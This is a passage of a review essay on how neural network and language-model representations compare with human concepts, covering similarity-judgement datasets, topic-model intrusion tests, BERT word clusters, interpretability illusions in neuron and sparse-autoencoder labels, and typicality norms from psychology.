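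It found between 2 and 268 dimensions across human judgements, brain recordings, word associations and CLIP's representations. For the datasets with few missing entries, the dimensions reproduced the similarities well, with a median R² of 0.88, where 1 is perfect. CLIP's dimensions included colour and whether something is alive.

The ban on negative numbers largely determines which dimensions the method finds. Without it, we could rotate all the rows of W and get the same similarities, for the same reason that Locatello and colleagues' two descriptions fit the same images. For example, rotating two items' rows, (1, 0) and (0, 1), by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), which the method rules out because one entry is negative. The constraint tends to produce dimensions that people can name, but it comes from the researchers, not the network.

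In simulations, the method also detected known dimensions at higher levels of noise than RSA did, particularly dimensions that contributed little to the overall similarities. That could make it useful for finding minor concepts such as "royal". But the simulations favoured the method because the researchers built the data from non-negative dimensions and gave the method the correct number of them.

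### Broad and narrow distinctions

Most THINGS triplets contain three quite different objects, so they mainly test broad distinctions. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) introduced a dataset called Levels to separate broad distinctions from narrow ones. Its coarse triplets contain three very different kinds of thing, its fine triplets contain three things from the same category, and its class-boundary triplets test whether people and networks can tell where one category ends and another begins.

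AligNet is a method intended to make networks more humanlike. It fits a transformation of one network to the THINGS data, uses that network as a teacher to label a large number of ImageNet triplets, and trains other networks to reproduce those labels. The table gives the percentage of triplets on which networks agreed with the most common human answer.

| Triplets | Agreement among people | Original networks | After AligNet |
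|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 61.9 | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 |
| Fine | 65.9 | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 |
| Class-boundary | 89.2 | 82.0–93.7 for classifiers and caption-trained networks; 70.4 for a captioning network | up to 93.2 |

Several networks score higher than the rate at which people agree with each other, because the scoring counts only the most common human answer as correct. In the knife, table and candelabra example, a network that picks the knife agrees with only 60% of people but gets full credit. The scores therefore don't show that these networks capture human similarity judgments better than people do.

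The original networks did best at class boundaries, which networks learn from labels, and worst on coarse triplets. One ImageNet classifier scored 36.1% on the coarse triplets, barely better than guessing. It placed lizards near some plants and fruits that resembled them in texture, colour or background. After alignment with AligNet, it placed them near other animals. The choice of layer may explain some of its low score, because Muttenthaler and colleagues found in 2022 that the final layer of ordinary classifiers matched people better than the one before it.

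Training a network to recognise categories only requires it to keep them apart, so the training does little to place lizards nearer to dogs than to fruit. This may explain why clusters can match individual labels well while the distances between clusters don't match people's judgements.

AligNet also made the networks more like each other. We'd expect this after training them all to copy one teacher, so it isn't evidence that they already shared a hidden human structure. More surprisingly, the networks' uncertainty on coarse triplets became moderately correlated with how long people took to answer (0.48 to 0.51, compared with at most 0.18 before), and the networks generally got better at recognising new categories from one example.

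Networks that match people's choices may also have features that are easier to interpret. Colin and colleagues found a rank correlation of about 0.85 between how well people could interpret a network's features and how well the network matched people's choices in THINGS. For Levels, the correlation was 0.6 to 0.7 and not significant. Although the correlations are strong, the evidence is weak because the reported p-values imply that the comparison included only six networks.

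Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, used a stricter test of fine distinctions. RSA takes it as given which object is which. Takahashi and colleagues instead hid this information, and tried to work it out from the distances alone. Their method looks for the assignment Γ of human objects to network objects that minimises

Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

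Here D contains the distances between objects for people, D′ contains those for the network, and Γᵢₖ is the extent to which human object i corresponds to network object k. If the network arranges objects as people do, the dog in one system should be matched to the dog in the other. Random guessing would match one object in 1,854 correctly.

Some versions of CLIP matched about 20% of objects correctly, and one reached 26.2%. Some classifiers matched about 10%. All the self-supervised networks were at chance, even though clusters from several of them had followed THINGS's broad categories about as well as clusters from classifiers. RSA correlations had hardly differed between the two types of network, at around 0.4 for both.

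SimCLR networks trained only on ImageNet's photographs were at chance, but two of them matched about 10% of objects after further training on the labels for those photographs. The photographs and the architecture hadn't changed, so the labels must be responsible for the improvement. The amount of data seems less important, since a self-supervised network trained on a billion pictures never got above 1.5%.

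These percentages partly measure how hard the assignment is to find. Several CLIP networks and classifiers also scored near chance until the researchers used the correct answers to pick the best of 500 attempts. A low score could therefore mean that the search failed rather than that the network lacks the human arrangement. The self-supervised networks stayed at chance even with this help, so a failed search is less likely to explain their scores.

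### Context

A single transformation W gives every pair of pictures one fixed similarity. People's judgements change with context, as in Born and colleagues' example of a deer that makes people group a horse-drawn cart with a dog instead of a canoe. In that April 2026 study, the researchers used a small network to compute a different transformation for each context picture. The similarity of pictures i and j in context c is

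s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ

where the matrix A_c depends on the context picture. The rest of the procedure resembles the fitting of W, so a comparison with a fixed transformation shows how much context adds.

DINOv2, a self-supervised network, reached 53.6% accuracy without fitting, 59.0% with a fixed transformation and 65.7% with a context-dependent one. The AligNet version of the same network reached 57.7%, 59.8% and 68.7%. In both cases, context added more than the fixed transformation did. Across all six networks, context added about 7 to 10 percentage points, a relative gain of 11% to 17%.

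The three AligNet versions scored similarly, from 67.2% to 68.7%. This could mean that context and human weights together remove most of the differences between networks. Avitan and Golan's simulations suggest it could equally mean that a very flexible fit makes any good network look the same. The study trained the model on more than a million judgements, but each came from one person, so the model learned how context affects the average answer, not whether it affects everyone in the same way.

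### Words and pictures together

THINGS contains only photographs. *Aligned Machine*, a benchmark from November 2026, also covers words. Li, Groos and Bent showed people two pairs of items, such as two pairs of words or two pairs of pictures, and asked which pair was more similar. They collected 2,875 answers from 115 people and compared them with 12 networks that turn words or pictures into vectors.

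Networks trained only on text agreed with people on 57% to 69% of comparisons; random guessing would score 50%. Networks that handle both words and pictures, all versions of CLIP or its relative SigLIP, scored 52.2% to 56.5% overall. They did best comparing pictures with pictures (58.5% to 63.5%), worse comparing pictures with words, and worst on words alone, where some fell below 50%.

The low scores are hard to interpret because people barely agreed with each other. For comparisons with exactly two answers, the two people agreed 52.8% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.056 for these comparisons and 0.077 for those with three answers. Much of this disagreement probably arose because the researchers paired words at random, so people often had to decide which of two unrelated pairs was more closely related.

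Li and colleagues don't report a noise ceiling, but their figures allow a rough estimate. For the 75 comparisons with at least 11 answers, p(1 − p) averaged 0.20, where p is the share of people choosing the second pair, so the more popular choice got at most about 72% of the answers on average. If that holds for the other comparisons, the best text network, at 69%, may have little room to improve.

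Disagreement among people can't explain why CLIP did worse than the text networks on words, since all the networks were tested on the same comparisons and scored against the same human answers. Yet CLIP matched people best in Takahashi and colleagues' test with photographs. Training on captions seems to bring a network's arrangement of pictures closer to people's, but not its arrangement of words.

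## Topic models and BERT word clusters read by annotators

Algorithms can also group words, and researchers have asked people to judge such groups since at least 2009. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) tested topic models, which sort the words in a collection of documents into themes. Topic models are much older and simpler than today's language models, and they learn only which words occur in the same documents. The tests therefore measure how closely these co-occurrence statistics alone can match human concepts.

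A topic is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. A topic about art, for example, gives high probabilities to "gallery" and "museum" and a very low one to "legislation". Each document has its own mix of topics, and the probability of word w in document d is

p(w | d) = Σₖ p(w | k) p(k | d)

where p(w | k) is the word's probability in topic k and p(k | d) is the topic's share of the document. If an article is 60% art and 40% business, and "gallery" has a probability of 2% in the art topic and 0.1% in the business topic, the model expects it to make up 1.24% of the article's words.

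The researcher chooses the number of topics. The algorithm then adjusts the topics and each document's mix of topics to make the words in the documents as probable as possible. Words that often occur in the same documents end up in the same topic, because one topic can then predict them all. The model ignores word order and has no information about what the words mean.

### Finding the intruder

In the word-intrusion test, a person sees a topic's five most probable words mixed with an intruder, a word improbable in this topic but probable in another. In the list dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow, most people pick "apple". The topic's score is the share of people who find the intruder, and random guessing would give about 17%. Ghorbani and colleagues later used the same idea to test ACE's image clusters.

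One topic from the New York Times had the top words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people who saw it picked "taxis" as the intruder, so at most one found the real intruder, and the topic scored no more than 12.5%, which is worse than guessing. The score was this low because nearly all of them agreed that "taxis" didn't belong. The model may have put it there because articles about New York politics often mention taxis. A topic with no theme would also score low, but people's answers would be spread over all six words. Distinguishing the two cases requires looking at the individual answers.

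The topic-intrusion test checks whether topics fit documents. People read an article's title and first few sentences, then saw four topics, each shown as eight words. Three had the largest shares of the article according to the model, and the fourth was an intruder with a small share. The score for each answer is

log (share of the true intruder / share of the topic the person chose)

which is 0 if the person finds the intruder. If the intruder's share is 1% and the person picks a topic with a share of 20%, the score is log 0.05, or about −3. People agreed with the model about articles on narrow subjects, such as the dance Lindy Hop. They agreed less about the article "Book", which touches on history, science and commerce.

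Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 and 150 topics each, to 8,447 New York Times articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles. They removed names because early trials had required too much specialist knowledge. Eight Amazon Mechanical Turk workers answered each question and were told to judge the meanings of words and ignore grammar and spelling.

The researchers also measured how well each model predicted the words in a held-out fifth of the articles. The correlated topic model, which learns which topics tend to occur together, usually predicted best, but people usually did worst on its topics. In most cases people did best on the topics from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a simpler model. Across all the models, better prediction tended to go with lower word-intrusion scores. The differences in prediction were small, and on Wikipedia with 150 topics, the correlated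 model gave words a typical probability only about 4% higher than LDA did.

The results show that a model can predict text well without producing groups that people recognise, but factors other than good fit may have made the topics less meaningful. In the correlated model, an intruder can come from a closely related topic, which makes it harder to spot, just as distractors from the nearest cluster made the task harder with Laina and colleagues' pictures. The best-fitting models also had more, and therefore narrower, topics.

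### Scores that replace people

Human tests are slow and expensive, so researchers looked for a score that a computer could calculate. The most common one, normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), measures how often two of a topic's top words occur near each other:

NPMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] / −log p(a, b)

Here p(a) is the probability that a short stretch of text, usually ten words, contains word a, and p(a, b) is the probability that it contains both words. Words that occur together no more often than chance score 0, and words that never occur apart score 1. If each word occurs in 1% of stretches and both occur in 0.5%, the score is 0.74. The probabilities come from a large reference collection, so NPMI compares one dataset statistic with another.

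Lau and colleagues found in 2014 that NPMI correlated with human judgements, and developers of topic models largely stopped asking people to judge their topics. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues reviewed 40 papers on neural topic models in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (2021) and found that none had used human judges to test whether the topics made sense.

They then compared LDA with two neural models on Wikipedia and the New York Times, with at least 15 people judging each topic. They calculated that the 2009 study's eight people per question were too few to detect differences between models reliably. One neural model scored clearly highest on NPMI. People found intruders more easily in that model's topics, but rated LDA's topics higher. About a fifth of the significant differences in even the best automated score corresponded to no meaningful difference in people's judgements.

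Part of the problem was that automated scores favoured obscure topics. People were familiar with the words in the winning model's topics only 70% of the time, compared with over 90% for the other two models. Other topics made sense only to someone who knew the New York Times. One included "bedroom", "bath", "taxes", "broker" and "weeks", which appear together in the paper's property listings but which few people would think of as a category. Its NPMI was high, but only 23% of people found the intruder, barely more than would have by guessing.

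Newer topic models have the same problem. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 16,917 articles from philosophy-of-science journals. Five philosophy students looked for the intruders. Top2Vec had the highest automated coherence (0.72 to 0.80) but the lowest human accuracy (69%). BERTopic had the second-lowest coherence (0.52 to 0.62) and the highest accuracy (90%). Top2Vec's intruders were probably among the easier ones to spot, so hard questions don't explain its low accuracy. Some newer scores use language models instead of word counts, but *ProxAnn* (2025) reports that these also have no clear relationship to human judgements.

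### Clusters of words in BERT

BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, represents the same word differently in different sentences, whereas a topic model treats every occurrence of a word in a document alike. BERT learned mainly by predicting hidden words from the rest of the sentence. In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered BERT's word representations and asked people whether the clusters made sense.

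They started with 250,000 sentences from 2018 news. To save memory, they dropped grammatical words such as "the", words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times. This left about 210,000 word occurrences and excluded the most common words from the results.

The clustering was hierarchical. It starts with every occurrence in its own cluster, then repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the within-cluster sum of squares, the quantity that k-means also tries to minimise. Merging clusters A and B adds

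[n(A) n(B) / (n(A) + n(B))] × ‖m(A) − m(B)‖²

where n is the number of items in a cluster and m is its mean. For the four coloured shapes in the first section, joining two objects of the same colour adds 0.5 and joining two of the same shape adds 2, so the method groups them by colour. Dalvi and colleagues stopped at 1,000 clusters, a number they chose to avoid many very large or very small ones. The order of the mergers also shows which clusters are siblings, meaning that they would merge with each other next.

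Three annotators judged 279 randomly chosen clusters from BERT's last layer. They saw each cluster as a word cloud, along with the sentences its words came from, and decided whether it was meaningful. If it had a sibling, they also decided whether the two formed a meaningful group together. They could answer "yes", "no" or "don't know", and they named the groups they found meaningful. A consolidation step then settled disagreements.

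In the final answers, 243 of the clusters (87.1%) were meaningful, as were 142 of 187 combined pairs (75.9%). Of the 174 labels, 152 concerned meaning, 21 concerned spelling or word form, and one concerned position in the sentence. One pair of sibling clusters separated decimals in percentages from decimals in sums of money. Another cluster grouped "housekeeper" and "maid" with "mothers" and "granny", even where the sentence didn't indicate anyone's sex, probably because BERT's training texts often used these job titles for women.

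Dalvi and colleagues call the agreement substantial. Fleiss's kappa, another chance-corrected score, was 0.61 for the first question and 0.64 for the second. But these figures measure each annotator's agreement with the consolidated answers, which that annotator helped determine. On the first question, annotators matched the consolidated answer 91.7% of the time. If that answer was always the majority view, each annotator was outvoted on 8.3% of clusters, so any two annotators agreed on about 83%. Because nearly nine in ten answers were "yes", chance alone would produce about 78% agreement. Corrected for chance, agreement between two annotators would then be only 0.2 to 0.3.

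The 87% is also less impressive than it looks. The instructions counted a cluster as meaningful if its words were similar in meaning, grammar or spelling, whereas Chang and colleagues had told people to ignore grammar and spelling. The annotators named the clusters after seeing them. The study didn't include an untrained BERT as a baseline or compare the clusters with category norms, which are psychologists' records of what people list when asked to name members of a category such as birds.

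Annotating every layer would have cost too much, so the researchers compared layers using automatic tags. A cluster matched a tag if 90% of its words had that tag. In the last layer, 30% of the 1,000 clusters matched a part of speech and 23% matched a pattern of capital letters. Only 3.9% matched a category in WordNet, a dictionary that organises words by meaning.

The words in many clusters had only a string of letters in common in the lowest layers of the network. Clusters based on suffixes were most common a little below the middle, and those based on parts of speech and other grammatical tags were most common in the middle and upper layers. Dalvi and colleagues summarise this as a shift from shallow properties of words to semantic relations.

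Clusters matched the categories of WordNet and of a psychological word list most often in BERT's lowest layers, and matches declined after the middle layers. Low layers already had clusters for family relations and directions in space. Greater depth seems to add information about how a word is used in its sentence, such as whether a number is a percentage or a price, rather than about meaning in general.

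### Words with the same ending

One of the clusters contains superlative adjectives, which share the ending "-est". Human concepts, BERT's task and the text could each explain this cluster. English speakers understand superlatives, even if they don't know the term. Grouping superlatives also helps BERT predict hidden words, since "tallest" and "oldest" both fit the gap in "the ___ building in town" but "taller" doesn't. The shared ending is also in the text itself, regardless of what BERT has learned.

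Borderline words would help decide between these explanations. A cluster based on spelling should include "forest" and "harvest". One based on grammar should leave them out but include "worst", a superlative that doesn't end in "-est".

In BERT's lowest layers, spelling is the more likely basis for the clusters. BERT splits rare words into pieces, and Dalvi and colleagues averaged the pieces' representations, so words that share a piece start out similar. This would happen even in an untrained BERT.

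This explanation fits less well a few layers up, where suffix clusters peaked but clusters based on other strings of letters became rarer. Dalvi and colleagues point out that "-ful" turns a noun into an adjective, while a string such as "ome" has no grammatical role. BERT may preserve the endings that help it predict words. If so, these clusters are abstractions useful for its task that also match concepts from grammar.

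### One neuron, three names

Dalvi and colleagues clustered only words from news articles. Different texts might have led to different names for the clusters, as Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found for individual neurons. They represented each sentence by the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer computes for a marker at the start of the sentence, and treated each number as a neuron. Their 624,712 sentences came from questions on Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text and a collection of online novels.

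On Quora, the sentences with the highest values for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, they described events on particular dates. In the novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

To find out how common this was, two annotators judged each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the set contained a neuron's strongest examples, the strongest examples for a random direction or a random sample.

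| Source of the ten sentences | Number of sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sample | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Across the four collections, annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did. Since a random direction is an arbitrary mixture of all 768 numbers, a clear pattern among its strongest examples is no evidence that BERT uses that direction to represent a concept.

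The effect depends on how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences from different collections occupy different regions, so a simple classifier can usually identify a sentence's collection. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together. The strongest examples for any direction come from one edge of a region, so they tend to have something in common.

Suppose each sentence is represented by only two numbers. On Quora, questions about songs are at (3, 0) and questions about jobs are at (1, 0). On Wikipedia, sentences about dated events are at (0, 3) and sentences about plants are at (0, 1). A direction that adds the two numbers gives songs and dated events a score of 3, and jobs and plants a score of 1. An annotator who saw only Quora would name it "songs", and one who saw only Wikipedia would name it "dated events". Each name fits the examples its annotator saw but doesn't describe the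 whole direction.

A few unusual sentences also appear in the top tens of many neurons. On Quora, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others filled 48% of the top-ten places, and one question about a rap lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But removing the most distant 10% of sentences didn't get rid of the illusion. Annotators may have imagined some of the patterns, since one reported 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

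Some directions kept their meaning across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five bands by a neuron's value and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one band to the next. Within a single collection, this was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed the pattern in all four collections, still far more than expected by chance. These were mostly common words, such as "can", "is" and "she".

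A name based on a neuron's strongest examples from one collection is therefore only a hypothesis about how the neuron behaves elsewhere. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing the name on several collections, and their use of bands suggests checking weaker examples too. Even a name that passes these tests doesn't show whether the model uses the direction, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes is a separate, causal question.

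### Newer language models

Recent studies have looked for similar problems in larger language models, mostly by examining sparse autoencoder latents that another language model names after reading examples. They also find that a latent's name can depend on which examples the model reads, but their methods differ, so they don't directly replicate the BERT result.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, had a language model name the same latents using four collections: the Pile and C4 (both general web text), Wikipedia and computer code. They then scored how well each name predicted where the latent was active. The latents came from two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

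Latents that scored well with one collection often scored badly with another. The researchers measured consistency as the share of score variation that comes from stable differences between latents, and treated values below 0.5 as poor. Across collections, consistency ranged from 0.02 to 0.41, depending on the model and the type of score. But new random examples from the same collection gave similarly poor consistency (−0.08 to 0.35), so much of the instability is probably sampling noise. The wording of the names also stayed similar across collections, unlike the patterns annotators found for BERT's neurons.

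Individual cases show how latents get misnamed. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that an existing method had named "third-person singular verbs", although it responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. *From Input to Output* (2026) tested latents by putting single words into short template sentences. One latent responded strongly to "endforeach", a programming keyword that appeared in none of the latent's published examples.

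Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether the names given to latents for Gemma-3-27B still fit when the language changes but the meaning stays the same. The names came from Neuronpedia, a public directory of latents. Karne chose latents whose names described content and that responded to both an English sentence and a reworded Russian translation, then tested them on the same sentence in Serbian. Serbian can be written in Latin or Cyrillic script, with an exact conversion between them, so Karne could change the script without changing the words.

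In a late layer, the latents did not respond to 7% of English paraphrases, 26% of Serbian sentences in Latin script and 35% of the same sentences in Cyrillic. One latent named "Olympic athletes" responded to a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. The comparison between languages favours English and Russian, because Karne selected latents that had already responded to them. This selection can't explain the gap between the two Serbian scripts. Karne suggests that the gap reflects the training data, since Cyrillic Serbian is scarce on the web. If so, latents follow human concepts most reliably in the kinds of text that the model saw most often.

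## Language-model word clusters and the categories of psychology

Dalvi and colleagues' annotators named BERT's word clusters after seeing them. Decades earlier, psychologists had recorded how well words fit common categories, so researchers can also compare clusters with human judgements that no language model could have influenced.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used three classic datasets. Eleanor Rosch published 48 words in eight categories in 1973 and 552 words in ten categories in 1975. Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg published 449 words in 18 categories in 1978. The paper reports a total of 1,049 words in 34 categories, although the category counts add up to 36.

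People rated each word's typicality, meaning how good an example it is of its category. They considered an orange a more typical fruit than a squash, and a dress more typical clothing than a bandaid. The psychologists supplied the category names, so the division into categories is largely theirs, and some members are doubtful. Rosch's list of birds, for example, includes the bat. Putting "bat" in a different cluster therefore counts as a mismatch with human judgment, although most people would say that a bat is not a bird.

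### Matching the categories

The researchers took representations of these words from more than 40 language models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters. They used the input embeddings, which are the fixed vectors a model looks up before any processing, and the representations from every later layer after the model had processed the word in a short sentence such as "This is a robin." They grouped the words with k-means and compared the clusters with the human categories by adjusted mutual information (AMI), where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. They set the number of clusters to the number of human categories, so the algorithm received that one piece of information from people.

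Shani and colleagues report an average AMI of about 0.45 for input embeddings and 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60, at least as high as models 100 times its size. Suppose there are ten categories of 55 words and ten clusters of the same size, and that most of each cluster's words come from one category and the rest come evenly from the other nine. An AMI of 0.55 would then mean that about 78% of a cluster's words come from its main category.

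The figure for input embeddings is doubtful, because the paper's appendix lists scores for most of the models on each dataset, and none is above 0.29. Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.004 on Rosch's 1973 words and 0.035 on her 1975 words. The appendix has problems too, since it gives negative values for a score that can't be negative.

But Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, repeated the analysis with eight models and got low scores for input embeddings, from 0.06 to 0.12. In the ten-category example, a score of 0.1 means only about 40% of a cluster's words come from its main category. Bolik et al. used a different clustering algorithm and a slightly stricter version of AMI, but these differences are unlikely to explain a drop from 0.45 to 0.1. The models' best layers scored 0.30 to 0.49, so most of the match probably appears only once a model has processed the word.

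The match also depends on training. Shani and colleagues tested 57 published copies of OLMo-7B saved throughout its training. AMI rose from near zero after 1,000 training steps to about 0.45 after 100,000, so the architecture alone doesn't produce these groups.

### What word counts can recover

The comparison also included two much older and simpler methods, word2vec and GloVe, which give each word a single vector regardless of the sentence it appears in. Word2vec trains a very small network to predict words from their neighbours. GloVe starts from a table of how often words occur near each other, and looks for vectors w and v such that

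wᵢ · vⱼ + bᵢ + cⱼ ≈ log Xᵢⱼ

Xᵢⱼ is the number of times word j occurs near word i, and b and c adjust for how common the words are. "Robin" and "sparrow" both occur near words such as "nest" and "wings", so they get similar vectors.

Shani and colleagues report that clusters from word2vec and GloVe match the human categories about as well as clusters from the best layers of modern language models. Word co-occurrence is therefore enough to recover much of the category structure. A large model's match with human categories doesn't show that it has formed human concepts, because GloVe does about as well by fitting a table of co-occurrence counts.

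The large models may still have such concepts, but this test can't detect them. The counts also depend on human concepts, because people wrote the texts and their ideas about birds influenced which words they put near "robin". A more informative test would use words whose usual contexts suggest a different grouping from their category. For example, an albatross is a bird, but the word often appears near words about ships or golf. If a model still grouped "albatross" with "robin", it would be relying on more than the word's most common contexts.

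The amount of training text seems to matter too. When Shani and colleagues translated the words into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian with Google Translate, larger models matched the categories better than smaller ones, whereas size made no consistent difference in English. They suggest that only the larger models had learned from enough text in the other languages.

### Typical and untypical members

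Two systems can put the same words in a category and still disagree about which are the best examples. To test this, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between each word and its category's name, such as "penguin" and "bird". They then compared these similarities with people's typicality ratings using Spearman's correlation, which considers only the order of the items. The table shows some of the results, with "best layer" meaning the layer whose clusters best matched the categories.

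| Representation | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| GloVe | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| BERT-large, input embeddings | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| BERT-large, best layer | −0.12 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3 70B, input embeddings | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 70B, best layer | −0.11 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The correlations were below 0.2 for most models. Word2vec did better on all three datasets than the best layer of any large model. BERT-large and Llama 3 70B matched typicality worse in the layers that best separated the categories.

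The paper is somewhat unclear about what the correlations measure. Its main text describes similarity to the category's name, but the table captions describe similarity to the centre of a cluster. According to the captions, higher human scores also mean lower typicality, so a positive correlation would indicate a mismatch with human judgements unless the researchers reversed the scores first, which they presumably did.

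Another problem is that the correlations seem to pool all the words in a dataset instead of treating each category separately. For Rosch's 48 words from 1973, the tables mark a correlation of 0.301 as significant but not one of 0.280, which fits the significance threshold of about 0.285 for 48 items. The other two datasets also fit this pattern.

Pooling categories can hide a good match between a model's similarities and people's ratings. Suppose people rate robin, pigeon and penguin as 3, 2 and 1 for typicality, and do the same for chair, lamp and vase. A model gives the birds similarities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 to "bird", and gives the furniture 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to "furniture". It orders the items in both categories exactly as people do, but the pooled correlation is only 0.48, because every bird scores higher than every piece of furniture.

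Pooling probably isn't the main reason for the low correlations, though. Bolik and colleagues computed them separately for each category and still found values scattered around zero.

The models also had less information than people did. People rated "bat" under the heading "bird", so they knew that it meant the animal. The models were given "This is a bat", in which the word could also mean sports equipment. People were also asked specifically about typicality, and the models were not, so the similarity between "penguin" and "bird" may also depend on other things, such as how general a word is.

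### Are human categories inefficient?

Shani and colleagues explain the difference between people and models as a difference in strategy. In their view, language models compress aggressively, while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve more meaning. They base this on a score that adds the cost of describing a grouping to the spread within its groups:

L = I(X; C) + β × (1/n) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − m(i)‖²

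I(X; C) = log₂ n − (1/n) Σ_c n_c log₂ n_c

n is the number of words, n_c is the number in group c, and m(i) is the average representation of the group that contains word i. I(X; C) is the number of bits of information that a word's group gives about which word it is. It is 0 when all the words are in one group and highest when each word has its own. β, which the researchers set to 1, is the weight given to the spread. A grouping with a lower L counts as more efficient.

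The four coloured shapes from the first section show how the score works. Any split into two pairs has I = 2 − 1 = 1 bit. In the original coordinates, the colour split has an average squared distance of 0.25, so L is 1.25. The shape split averages 1, so L is 2. Someone who sorts by shape therefore looks less efficient than k-means, which sorts by colour. If we multiply the shape coordinate by four, the colour split scores 5 and the shape split still scores 2. The same person, still sorting by shape, now looks more efficient than someone who sorts by colour.

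The comparison between people and language models has the same problem. The researchers measured the spread of human categories and k-means clusters in each model's own representation, but k-means chooses its clusters to make that spread small. The model's clusters scored better for every number of clusters tested. Human categories could have overcome this built-in advantage only if they were much less equal in size, which would lower the first term. A fairer study would also score both groupings in a space built from human similarity judgements, such as the 66 dimensions that Hebart and colleagues derived for THINGS, where the model's clusters might well look inefficient.

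The explanation also doesn't fit the differences between models. If compression reduced nuance, the models with the most efficient clusters should match typicality worst. But BERT, the text networks of CLIP, word2vec and GloVe had less spread at a given level of complexity than models such as Llama, and most of them matched typicality better. The comparison is rough, because making all of a model's vectors longer increases the second term of L but not the first.

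The study also did not measure the flexible reasoning that human categories are supposed to support. It did compare L with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and found no significant correlation (−0.20). With only 13 models, it could easily have missed a moderate one.

Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, take the opposite view, that people's semantic categories are efficient, and conclude that human-like categories can emerge in language models through the same principle. Like Shani and colleagues, they draw on the information bottleneck, a theory of how to compress something while keeping information about a second variable that matters, such as what a speaker wants to convey. Shani and colleagues had no such variable, so they used the spread in the model's representation instead. Whether human categories are efficient depends on what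 they need to preserve, and there's no reason to expect them to preserve the distances between Llama's representations of words.

### Comparing words by their active latents

The distances between vectors might be a poor guide to what a model represents. A sparse autoencoder splits each representation into a few active latents, which researchers often interpret as concepts. If latents are closer to human concepts than the original vectors are, two birds should share many latents, and a typical bird should share more with "bird" than an atypical one does.

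Bolik and colleagues tested this on the same psychological datasets. They listed the latents that were active for each word and measured how much two lists overlapped:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If one word activates latents 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another activates 3, 4 and 5, the words share two of the five latents, so J is 0.4.

Autoencoder latents generally didn't match human categories better than ordinary cosine similarity did. With each method at its best layer, the latents had a higher AMI in only four of 35 combinations of models and autoencoders. All four involved the larger Gemma 3 models, and the biggest gain was from 0.397 to 0.444. For Llama 3.1 8B, AMI fell from 0.429 with cosine similarity to about 0.30 with latents.

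Correlations with typicality remained close to zero. The overlap scores followed the model's own cosine similarities more closely than they followed people's ratings, which makes sense because the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the model's representation.

The overlap measure may underrate the latents, because it ignores how strongly each one is active. A latent for birds counts no more than one that responds weakly to any noun after "This is a". Weighting the latents by their activity, or excluding those active for nearly every word, might give a better match. Even so, the result is a problem for the idea that a list of active latents works like a list of the features people have in mind.

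### From "shovel" to "yellow shovel"

If latents worked like such a list, adding a compatible adjective should add latents without removing any, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Bolik and colleagues wrote 200 series of phrases, each starting with a noun alone and then adding adjectives, up to five. They put every phrase into the sentence "This is a …" and recorded the latents active at the noun. The lost-latent rate is the share of the plain noun's active latents that become inactive when adjectives are added. If "shovel" activates 80 latents and 40 of them are inactive for "yellow shovel", the rate is 50%.

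The rate was typically between 20% and 60%. It was lower in the early layers and levelled off at around 50% in the deeper layers after a single adjective. Adding the other four adjectives raised it by roughly 20 points.

Sparse autoencoders don't always cause this loss. The researchers also trained autoencoders on artificial data made by adding known features together. In large enough autoencoders, two features occurring together activated nearly the same latents as the two features did separately, with overlap scores mostly between 0.8 and 1.

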